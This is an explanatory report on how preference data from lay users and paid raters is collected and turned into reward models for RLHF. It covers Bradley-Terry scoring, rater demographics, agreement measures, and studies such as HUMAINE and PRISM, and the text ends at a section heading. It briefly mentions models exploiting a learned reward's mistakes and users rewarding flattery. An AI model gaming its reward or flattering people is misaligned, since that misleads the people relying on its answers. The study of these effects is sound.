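# Preference data from lay users and from paid raters: who supplies it, how stable it is, and what it does to value learning

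## How human judgments are collected and turned into a reward

Preference data are records of what people think of an AI system's answers. The most common kind is a preference comparison, which contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which one someone chose. Developers train chatbots on these records because most people can choose between two answers to an open question, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. This training is part of a wider project called value learning, which means inferring from human judgments or behaviour what an AI system should aim for.

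The human judgments in these records come from ordinary users and paid raters. Users judge answers while using a chatbot for their own purposes. Paid raters often judge answers to questions they would never have asked. The standard training method turns all these choices into a single score without distinguishing between the two groups, then trains the system to score highly. A difference between the groups can therefore affect what the system is trained to aim for.

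### Following one choice

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Systems have changed a great deal since then, but the paper is still useful for following the method step by step.

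One of its sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose a customer types that in. The system writes two answers, one suggesting a holiday and a talk with a mentor, the other a change of profession. A contractor who has never met the customer reads the prompt, guesses what the customer was after, and picks the mentor. (In practice the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 of them.)

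A reward model is trained on that choice and all the others, which at this stage covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, which serves as a score for a given answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.

The contractor takes no part in the next stage, in which the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a system optimised too hard for a learned score begins to produce answers that score well only because of the score's mistakes. Developers can then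 collect new comparisons of the improved system's answers and repeat the process. Bai, Jones and colleagues did so about once a week at Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

So the contractor's view of the career advice affects the finished chatbot only through the reward model, which applies what it learned to prompts the contractor never saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

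One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The labels can also come from another AI system that does the choosing, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says outsiders do not know how developers of the latest models balance human and AI labels. Still, *Position*, a conference paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) on whether such labels reflect real preferences, argues that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

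### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the score of answer A minus the score of answer B the gap, *d*. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a person chooses A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. With a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73. The higher-scoring answer should therefore win about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

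Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and searching for the unknown scores that would have made them likely. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the algorithm gave to the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than its rival and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. In the second case, the same small adjustment to the scores reduces the penalty more.

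The formula uses only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 100 to every answer's score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose the average score of answers their contractors had written.

The 73% can be read in more than one way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, read such a probability as the share of the whole human population that prefers one answer. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a different reading, in which a person who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A. Because the formula has no term for who made the choice, 73 firm supporters of A and 27 firm supporters of B produce the same fitted gap as a hundred people who each pick A 73% of the time.

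Some information is lost before the formula is applied. Bai and colleagues let raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

### Lay users and paid raters

In this report, a lay user is a non-specialist who uses an AI system for their own purposes and gives feedback without pay. A paid rater is anyone who judges AI answers for money. Some are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit task by task through online marketplaces such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Others are annotators whom a specialist vendor trains and supplies under contract. The distinction between lay users and paid raters does not depend on expertise, since a crowd worker may know no more about the subject than a user does.

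It is tempting to treat the contrast as one difference, but it bundles three.

The obvious difference between users and paid raters is payment. Cai and Li point out that users have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently, and may click at random to get on with their work. An employer can check paid raters by planting questions with known answers among their tasks or presenting the same item twice. A chatbot company cannot easily check its users this way, because they decide what to ask. But pay also influences judgments. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors' preferences were shaped partly by the fact that the judging was a paid job and by who gave the instructions.

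A first-party judgment comes from the person who asked the question, and a third-party judgment comes from someone else. The customer who asked about enthusiasm for work knows whether the trouble is boredom or exhaustion, while the contractor has to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess may be wrong. Cai and Li call users the best experts on answers to their own queries. That seems right about what the user needed, but the user can't necessarily tell whether the answer is true. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, about whether the author of a prompt should judge the answers at all, since people may reward a system for flattering or agreeing with them.

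Finally, judgments depend on the standard the person applies. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own opinion, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a belief that somebody else has written into guidelines. In their hate speech example, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is a descriptive question, while "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with several pages of criteria attached, is a prescriptive one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could prefer different answers to the same prompt, even if their pay and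 personal opinions had not changed.

Guidelines never cover every case, so raters use some personal judgment even in prescriptive work. This blurs the line in practice, but most sources of preference data fall clearly enough on one side.

| Source | Paid? | Own prompt? | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and side-by-side choices inside a chatbot | No | Yes | Own opinion |
| Public voting sites, such as Chatbot Arena | No | Usually | Own opinion |
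| Volunteers in a research project | No | Depends on the project | Usually own opinion |
| Crowd workers asked for their own opinion | Yes | Depends on the project | Own opinion |
| Vendor annotators following a rubric | Yes | Usually not | Written guidelines |

The top and bottom rows differ in pay, ownership of the prompt and guidelines, so if a chatbot's users and a vendor's annotators prefer different answers, we cannot tell which of the three made the difference. The rows in between help separate them. Bai and colleagues' crowd workers were paid but wrote their own prompts and mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) has a related design, in which hired workers talked with a chatbot and rated the conversation, and outsiders then assessed some of the same conversations.

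A crowd worker who makes up a request because the task requires one has no use for the answer, even though they wrote the prompt.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly. Developers who want to train on these ratings need a method designed for single verdicts. A side-by-side choice inside a chatbot does fit the formula, though Lambert notes that companies may use such choices only to compare models, not to train them.

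Buying data from a vendor is the most elaborate method. The buyer and vendor agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. Lambert also says that professional workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models.

Many datasets treated as the public's view come from paid crowd workers, including PRISM, a widely used collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. "Human feedback" and "ordinary people" can fairly describe both lay users and crowd workers, so readers can't tell from either term whether somebody paid for the judgments. A small group can also supply most of the data. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure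 aligned the system to a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Preference labels have no answer key, so researchers often assess them by looking at agreement. The word covers two quite different measurements.

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same ten pairs of answers, each with a short answer and a long one, and judge them again two weeks later. In both rounds, Ana always picks the short answer and Ben always picks the long one. Inter-rater agreement, how often different people give the same judgment on the same item, is zero out of ten. Test-retest agreement, how often one person gives the same judgment on the same item at a later date, is ten out of ten for both of them.

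If Ana and Ben had both flipped coins instead, they would agree with each other on about five pairs, and each would match their own earlier choices on about five. Judged by inter-rater agreement alone, the coin-flippers look better than the two people with settled tastes. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish the two cases either, because in both the votes split about evenly between short and long, and the fitted gap is about zero. Yet a developer could learn from Ana and Ben's real choices that some people want brevity and others want detail, and could learn nothing from the coin flips. Telling the two cases apart requires the second round, which shows whether each person repeats their earlier choices.

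(Since coin-flippers agree half the time, researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which gives agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. Agreement of 75%, where chance alone would give 50%, makes a kappa of 0.5.)

Disagreement between raters can be informative. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the differing views cannot all hold. If raters were applying guidelines, Röttger and colleagues treat a split as a call to action, because either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. If raters were giving their own opinions, a split may reflect real differences or carelessness, and the inter-rater figure doesn't distinguish between them. High agreement doesn't prove quality either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*,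 observe that raters may agree because they all misread the task in the same way, and that agreement may not be a meaningful measure for preference judgments.

Raters' disagreement with themselves is harder to defend than their disagreement with each other. If Ana chooses the short answer on Monday and the long one two weeks later, with the same prompt and the same two answers, a second person's point of view can't explain the change. Ana may not have been paying attention, may have found the answers about equally good, or may have had no opinion and given one because the task required it. In a narrower set of cases, the change is defensible because Ana learned something in between or came to want something different. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which can carry partial information even though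 they vary.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, combine agreement between people with the consistency of each person's own answers. When people disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, they probably hold different views. If their own answers also change, the item is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult, or they may be doing poor work. Agreement among people who keep changing their own answers should be rare, and would suggest either a systematic error or a shift in the values of a whole population. This is a reasonable guide to possible causes, but the paper's experiments failed to validate it.

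Repeat measurement also has weaknesses. People who are asked again too soon may answer from memory. Tired people may lower their standards, a risk that *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "kind", will still pass every retest. The main difficulty is that somebody has to present the same item twice. A company can build that into a paid rater's working day, but a user who has already had the career advice has little reason to judge it again.

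## Who supplies the judgments, and whether it changes the result

A reward model reflects the preferences of whichever people supplied its data. Developers have published little about who these people are. Most of the available information comes from voluntary surveys of small teams, and some large datasets include no information about their contributors.

### Paid raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues report that of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest from seven other nationalities. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nine in ten had a university degree. With only 19 respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage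 points.

(More than half of them ticked "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, although Bangladesh is in South Asia. The published categories include no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably picked the nearest one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their data and values, gives the same 53% as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia, which is a different thing.)

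The hiring procedure probably mattered more than the raters' age or nationality. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it selected them partly by their opinions. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Candidates who disagreed sharply with the researchers about what makes a good answer were therefore less likely to be hired. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

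Anthropic's first helpfulness data, also from 2022, came from workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Bai and colleagues relied heavily on a core of about 30 select workers, roughly half from Upwork. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 115 annotators for the released data in its comparison of public datasets. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of the labour pool, based on a survey of 564 Americans with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status around the start of 2020. Three-quarters were between 31 and 55, 85% were white, half had at least a bachelor's degree, and 60% earned less than $60,000 a year. They were a good deal older than OpenAI's contractors. But these were not Anthropic's workers, and a core of 30 people could easily look different.

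Other early projects drew on different mixes of raters. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 62% of the 21 raters who answered a survey were women, and the group leaned white and American. DeepMind's raters for its Sparrow chatbot all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that 81% of them were white and about 12% were 55 or older. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowd workers, and that the workers might not reflect the system's eventual users.

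All these tables count each person once, but a reward model is trained on comparisons, and some people supply far more of them than others. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that searched the web to answer questions, and the five most active, 9% of the team, supplied about half the data. Bai and colleagues' data were similarly lopsided. Even an accurate survey of everyone who took part can therefore poorly describe whose judgments the model learned from.

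Later projects tried to recruit more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues hired 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers through Prolific in late 2023, at £9 an hour. The participants came from 75 countries of birth. Two of the samples, one British and one American, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, because the countries with the most Prolific workers would otherwise have filled most of the places. The full sample still leans white, Western and educated. Each participant held about six conversations, so no small group dominates the data.

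Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a larger collection called Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The median person completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. The researchers balanced age, gender and ethnicity within each country for 2,215 of the annotators. They avoid calling this subset representative because they did not match it on education or region.

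### Volunteers and users

OpenAssistant was a public effort in 2023 to build a free alternative to companies' private training data. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages, rated them and ranked answers in 35 languages, with English and Spanish dominating. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) attribute the large share of English to the project's roots in the English-speaking open-source community, and that of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish machine learning. They sent a survey to the project's chat channel and received 270 answers, about 2% of the number of volunteers. Most respondents were men, and their education and skill with AI varied. Here too, a small number of "power users" contributed a large share of the data.

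These volunteers were unpaid, but they don't fit the definition of lay users very well, and in some ways they were more like staff than customers. They wrote prompts to fill a dataset, followed written guidelines and earned points that counted towards public leaderboards. Volunteers gained points when others ranked their answers highly and could lose points when others voted those answers down, so the project rewarded people for pleasing its existing community.

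The Moral Machine is a better-known case of self-selection, though it didn't involve chatbots. The website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose to take part, and those who filled in the optional survey were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. A sample that large gives a very precise estimate of its participants' views, but its size doesn't make them more representative of the general public.

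Even less is known about the voters on Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes them as self-selected and anonymous. Their votes are not linked to age, gender or education. Kirk and colleagues place Chatbot Arena among datasets that draw on narrow communities and lean towards coding and similar tasks. That is a reasonable guess about who votes, but it is not based on a survey.

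More is known about ChatGPT's users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults who had given their age. They also guessed users' gender from their first names. In the first months after the launch in late 2022, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 slightly more than half had typically feminine ones. The user base changed a great deal in under three years, so user feedback from early 2023 came from a different population than feedback from 2025. These figures cover all users, and those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may be a different group.

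| Source | Contributors | What is known about them | How concentrated the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | 19 surveyed: young, educated, many Filipino or Bangladeshi | No figure |
| *WebGPT* | 56 contractors | Usually a degree or higher | Top 5 supplied about half |
| Anthropic's early data, Bai and colleagues | 115 in the released data | Recruited from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 20 supplied 80% |
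| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 crowd workers | Detailed profile of each person | About 6 conversations each |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 annotators | Balanced subset of 2,215 | Median of 26 conversations |
| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | Over 13,500 volunteers | 270 surveyed, mostly men | A few supplied a large share |
| Chatbot Arena | Anonymous visitors | No demographics | Unknown |

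### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

If young and old raters, or Filipino and British raters, preferred the same answers, a developer could hire whoever was available. The largest direct test of this is HUMAINE, a project in which Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people through Prolific in the United States and the United Kingdom and had them compare 28 models.

Each participant chose a topic and typed messages into a single box, which sent them to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant chose the better model, or called a tie, on four specific qualities and then overall. Sending identical messages to both models kept the comparison fair, because two separate conversations would soon have gone in different directions. An AI system checked for low-effort input, such as one-word messages, and the researchers removed participants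 after three warnings (fewer than 1.6% of the sample).

The researchers divided recruitment in the United States and the United Kingdom into 22 strata. Six were based on age, with three bands per country. Eight were based on ethnicity, with four groups per country, and eight on politics, with three affiliations in the United States and five parties in the United Kingdom. The strata overlap, so they aren't 22 separate groups of a thousand people. For example, a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belonged to three strata and could do the task once for each, with full pay each time.

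To separate the overlapping influences, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. They added a term for ties, and they gave each model a small adjustment for each demographic group. For models A and B, the advantage of A in the eyes of a particular rater is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3)(u_A − u_B)

where θ is a model's baseline skill, and u is the sum of that model's adjustments for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The chances of each verdict are then

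P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where ν sets how common ties are and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so that the chances add up to 1.

An invented example shows how the mix of raters affects the result. Suppose A and B have equal baseline skill, ν is 0.2, and B has no adjustments. Younger raters' adjustment for A is +0.3 and older raters' is −0.3. For a younger rater, η is about 0.17, which gives A a 53% chance of winning, B 38% and a tie 9%. For an older rater, the figures for A and B swap. If half the pool is young and half is old, the two models tie. If 80% of the pool is young, A wins 50% of comparisons to B's 41%, and a leaderboard would put A ahead, even though the models and each rater's preferences are the same as before.

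In the real data, age made the most difference. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for groups defined by political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Older raters also declared ties more often on the overall question, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

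Some shifts in rank would appear even between groups drawn at random, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a trivial difference between close scores can move a model several places. However, the strata were of broadly similar size, at 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each, so chance should have affected all three kinds of grouping to a similar degree. Even if the entire shift of 1.3 places by ethnicity were noise, the shift by age would still be well above it. I would therefore take the age effect seriously and treat the other two as weaker evidence.

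The top of the table was steadier than the middle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it led among the older cohorts in both countries. A developer using a lopsided sample would have lost little if they only wanted to identify the strongest model, but they could have chosen wrongly among the next ten.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to raters. Their conclusion, that evaluations need demographically balanced raters, is also a reason to buy the company's product. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the result false, and they have released the data for others to reanalyse. The study also leaves out gender, education and income, and covers only two rich English-speaking countries. Since every participant was a paid crowd worker, it cannot show how unpaid users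 would have ranked the same models.

### How a sample changes the winner in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with an older set of 21 models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall. The small version of Meta's Llama 2 dropped seven places among participants from Asia, while a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well when participants raised something controversial and poorly when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

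These regional shifts are larger than HUMAINE's average, but they are the extremes and come from much smaller groups. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the data, the order of the top ten models depended largely on chance. Early teams of 20 or 40 contractors were smaller still, though each contractor made far more comparisons. Extra comparisons from the same person reduce the noise in that person's verdicts, but they can't replace judgments from people who were never asked.

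PRISM's rankings also differed from Chatbot Arena's. The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. PRISM used paid raters and Arena used unpaid voters, but the two differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to that. PRISM's participants talked about abortion, religion and family, while Arena's voters often brought coding problems. PRISM also instructed its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which removes any advantage from length. Kirk and colleagues list the change of subject, the more diverse sample and the different incentives as possible causes, but their data cannot separate them.

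Their most useful experiment tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups from the American and British samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and imposed it on the whole population. Some groups were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were 100 people who were all men, all white or all 45 and over. They repeated the draws many times and measured how satisfied various populations would be with the chosen model.

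Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. In the American data, the choices of 100 men were worse for the population than those of 100 people drawn from everybody. More surprisingly, the choices of all-white groups were slightly better for the population as a whole than those of representative groups, but worse for people who were not white. The average can therefore improve while a minority loses, so whether the sample changed the result depends on whose outcomes we care about.

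No model was the first choice of most participants. The most popular model in the American sample won 45% of the time when a participant saw it next to three others, well above the 25% expected by chance. A perfectly representative panel would face the same limit if it had to pick one model for everyone.

### Fairness and toxicity

Rankings of whole chatbots combine many qualities. Other researchers have studied narrower judgments where we might expect politics and identity to matter more.

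*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness in content moderation. The researchers recruited 500 people from Prolific and 500 from Mechanical Turk, and showed each person 20 pairs of comments. The comments in a pair were often toxic and said much the same thing about two different groups, such as two religions. Participants judged whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other. Demographics and levels of disagreement were so similar across the two platforms that the researchers merged the data. For this task, at least, the choice of crowd-work marketplace made little difference.

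Age, politics and education were all associated with people's own answers. Gender was not, and neither race nor LGBTQ+ identity had a clear effect on them. People of 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of younger people of accepting unequal treatment. Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, and people who had stopped at high school had 0.79 times the odds of people with a bachelor's degree. (The paper's prose gives the age effect the other way round, with younger people keener on equal treatment, but the odds in its results table imply that older people were.)

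These odds ratios amount to differences of only a few percentage points. If 30% of younger people accepted unequal treatment, for example, an odds ratio of 0.85 would put older people at about 27%. Lerner and colleagues also chose the comment pairs because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the gaps may well be smaller on ordinary material.

The researchers then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each group. The classifier trained on older people's labels predicted 59% of older people's labels correctly, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The classifier trained on younger people's labels got 63% of them right, and one trained on everybody's got 66%. If each group had its own coherent standard, the first classifier should have scored highest. The training data did matter, since classifiers trained on different ages, races and genders performed measurably differently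 on a common test, but the differences followed no simple pattern of each group teaching a model its own views. The result is harder to interpret because these labels recorded what people thought the average American would say. The researchers used them because the earlier data they needed for training contained few personal opinions.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tuned chatbots on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Everyone's items came from the same pool, so choice of subject could not explain differences in the ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants gave ratings for emotional awareness 44% higher than white participants, and conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals.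 These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, not distances along the scale. The sample was young, with only 46 participants (about 4%) over 60, according to the paper's extended version.

Models tuned on ratings from liberal participants came out 5.0 percentage points ahead of models tuned on ratings from conservative participants. The gap was 4.7 points for white over Black participants and 3.4 points for female over male participants. So who the raters were had a modest effect on the finished model. I'm less sure that "ahead" means better, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if groups disagree about what emotional awareness looks like, the scores have to favor some group's view. Technical decisions also had sizeable effects.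 For example, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict.

### Differences within countries, and what the answers leave out

National culture might produce larger differences. In a survey separate from the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues questioned 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

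Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most prompts, the researchers had written or edited three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response. The values came from two scales that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale ran from traditional and religious to secular and rational. The other ran from concern with economic and physical security (survival values) to concern with individual autonomy (self-expression). On each scale, one answer sat at each end and one was balanced.

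In every country, people's average scores clustered around the middle, and a substantial share of people held each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional and security-minded or secular and security-minded. A rater's nationality is therefore a fairly weak predictor of which answer that rater will choose. A panel with the right number of people from each country could still miss most of the disagreement if the people chosen from each country happened to be similar.

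Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and found that nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the range the models covered. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, about as many as a rater normally sees, the set contained a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-minded one 30% of the time.

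Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, which limits what any choice of raters can achieve. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like an answer that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, the rater picks the best-written one, and that choice is recorded as a preference for secular answers. The researchers tested the problem by replacing human raters with an AI judge that always chose whichever answer better fitted a given set of values. Even with this unnaturally reliable rater, training on PRISM's original answers barely moved models towards the target values, and the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones at a rate close to chance. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, and trained on those instead, the win rates rose to around 70% to 90%.

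A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of raters and still learn almost nothing about a preference that none of the answers expressed. Studies like PRISM may also understate how much people differ. If raters had only similar answers to choose from, their choices would have differed less than their values. Community Alignment uses more varied answers for this reason.

### What demographics cannot show

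HUMAINE's age groups ranked models differently, and Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement inside every country. These findings are compatible, because groups can favor different answers even when most disagreement is within each group. Suppose 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer answer A to answer B, with equal numbers of each. A wins among the younger raters and B among the older, but the overall vote is split evenly, so the variance of a single choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.05 from the overall average, so age accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that variance, or 1%. The other 99% is disagreement among people in the same age group.

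Demographics can therefore predict an individual rater's preferences poorly and still determine which answer wins overall. They matter most when opinion is closely divided, because a small change in the mix of raters is then enough to change the winning answer. When 90% of every group prefers the same answer, the mix hardly matters.

Ali and colleagues measured disagreement within groups directly, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among women and among men. None of these groups comes close to agreeing on what is toxic. Each person rated an item only once, so we can't tell real differences of opinion from carelessness.

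Matching samples on demographics also leaves other differences. PRISM's census-matched samples roughly match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone in them had signed up to do paid tasks online. Of all PRISM's participants, 84% had used a language model, either directly or inside another product, but only 7% reported using one every day. A company's regular users have more practice. They may have learned to distrust a confident tone or skip the introductory paragraph, and a sample matched on age and gender would not reflect that.

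Raters' experience may matter even where their demographics don't. Saravanos and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about hypothetical technology products and checked whether they were paying attention. Age, gender and income did not predict who passed the check, but prior experience with the kind of technology did. Each step up in experience raised the odds of passing by about 62%. This is only weak evidence about preference judgments, because the study measured attention in a survey about adopting new products.

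The best result in this area, from Petrova and colleagues, has the same problem. Their model includes age, ethnicity and politics but not experience with AI. If the younger people in their sample used chatbots more often, any effect of that experience would show up as an effect of age.

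## What users and paid raters ask about: comparisons of conversation records

Raters can match the public in age, gender and experience with chatbots and still ask about different things. In many preference datasets, the person giving the feedback also chose the prompt, and a reward model learns only from the prompts in its training data. If nobody in the data asked about debt or bereavement, the model will still score answers on those subjects, but it will extrapolate the scores from other subjects.

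The mix of subjects can decide which model wins overall. Suppose model A wins 70% of comparisons about coding and model B wins 70% of those about personal advice. If 80% of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about personal advice, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of all comparisons. If only 20% are about coding, A wins 38%, even though the models and the raters' tastes are the same.

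### Callers to a bus information line

Long before RLHF, researchers worried that recruited subjects might not behave like real users. In the 2000s, teams that built telephone dialogue systems usually tested them by giving fixed tasks to college students or colleagues. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) checked whether such recruits behaved like the real users of Let's Go, an automated line that gave out Pittsburgh bus times when the transit authority's human operators were off duty.

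The researchers paid 39 people to make three calls each from a quiet laboratory. Maps and pictures showed them where they were supposed to go and when, so that the instructions wouldn't influence the words they used. The researchers then compared 102 of these calls with 200 calls from the public over four days.

The recruits talked more and took more turns. Real callers interrupted more often, asked for help more often and used the telephone keypad more. Most real callers began by naming a bus route, because they already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. Recruits often began with a place, probably because their task sheets gave them places. About 81% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the real callers' calls were counted as successes, which meant that the system looked something up and reported the result, whether or not it was what the caller needed.

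Payment was only one of several differences. The recruits also had a quiet room and a good telephone line, and they did not need to catch a bus. In a later review, *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) put more weight on motive. They define a real user as someone with a personal need for what the system offers, which includes a crowd worker who later returns unpaid because the system was useful. They argue that workers who are paid to finish a task have little reason to insist on the right answer. In one of their examples, a paid participant asks a restaurant system for Eritrean food, then says yes when the system asks them to confirm that they want "any kind of food".

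Eskenazi and colleagues print this dialogue beside a second one, in which a real user objects and explains what Eritrean food is like. They wrote the second dialogue themselves, so the pair illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it.

### Players and crowd workers in a fantasy game

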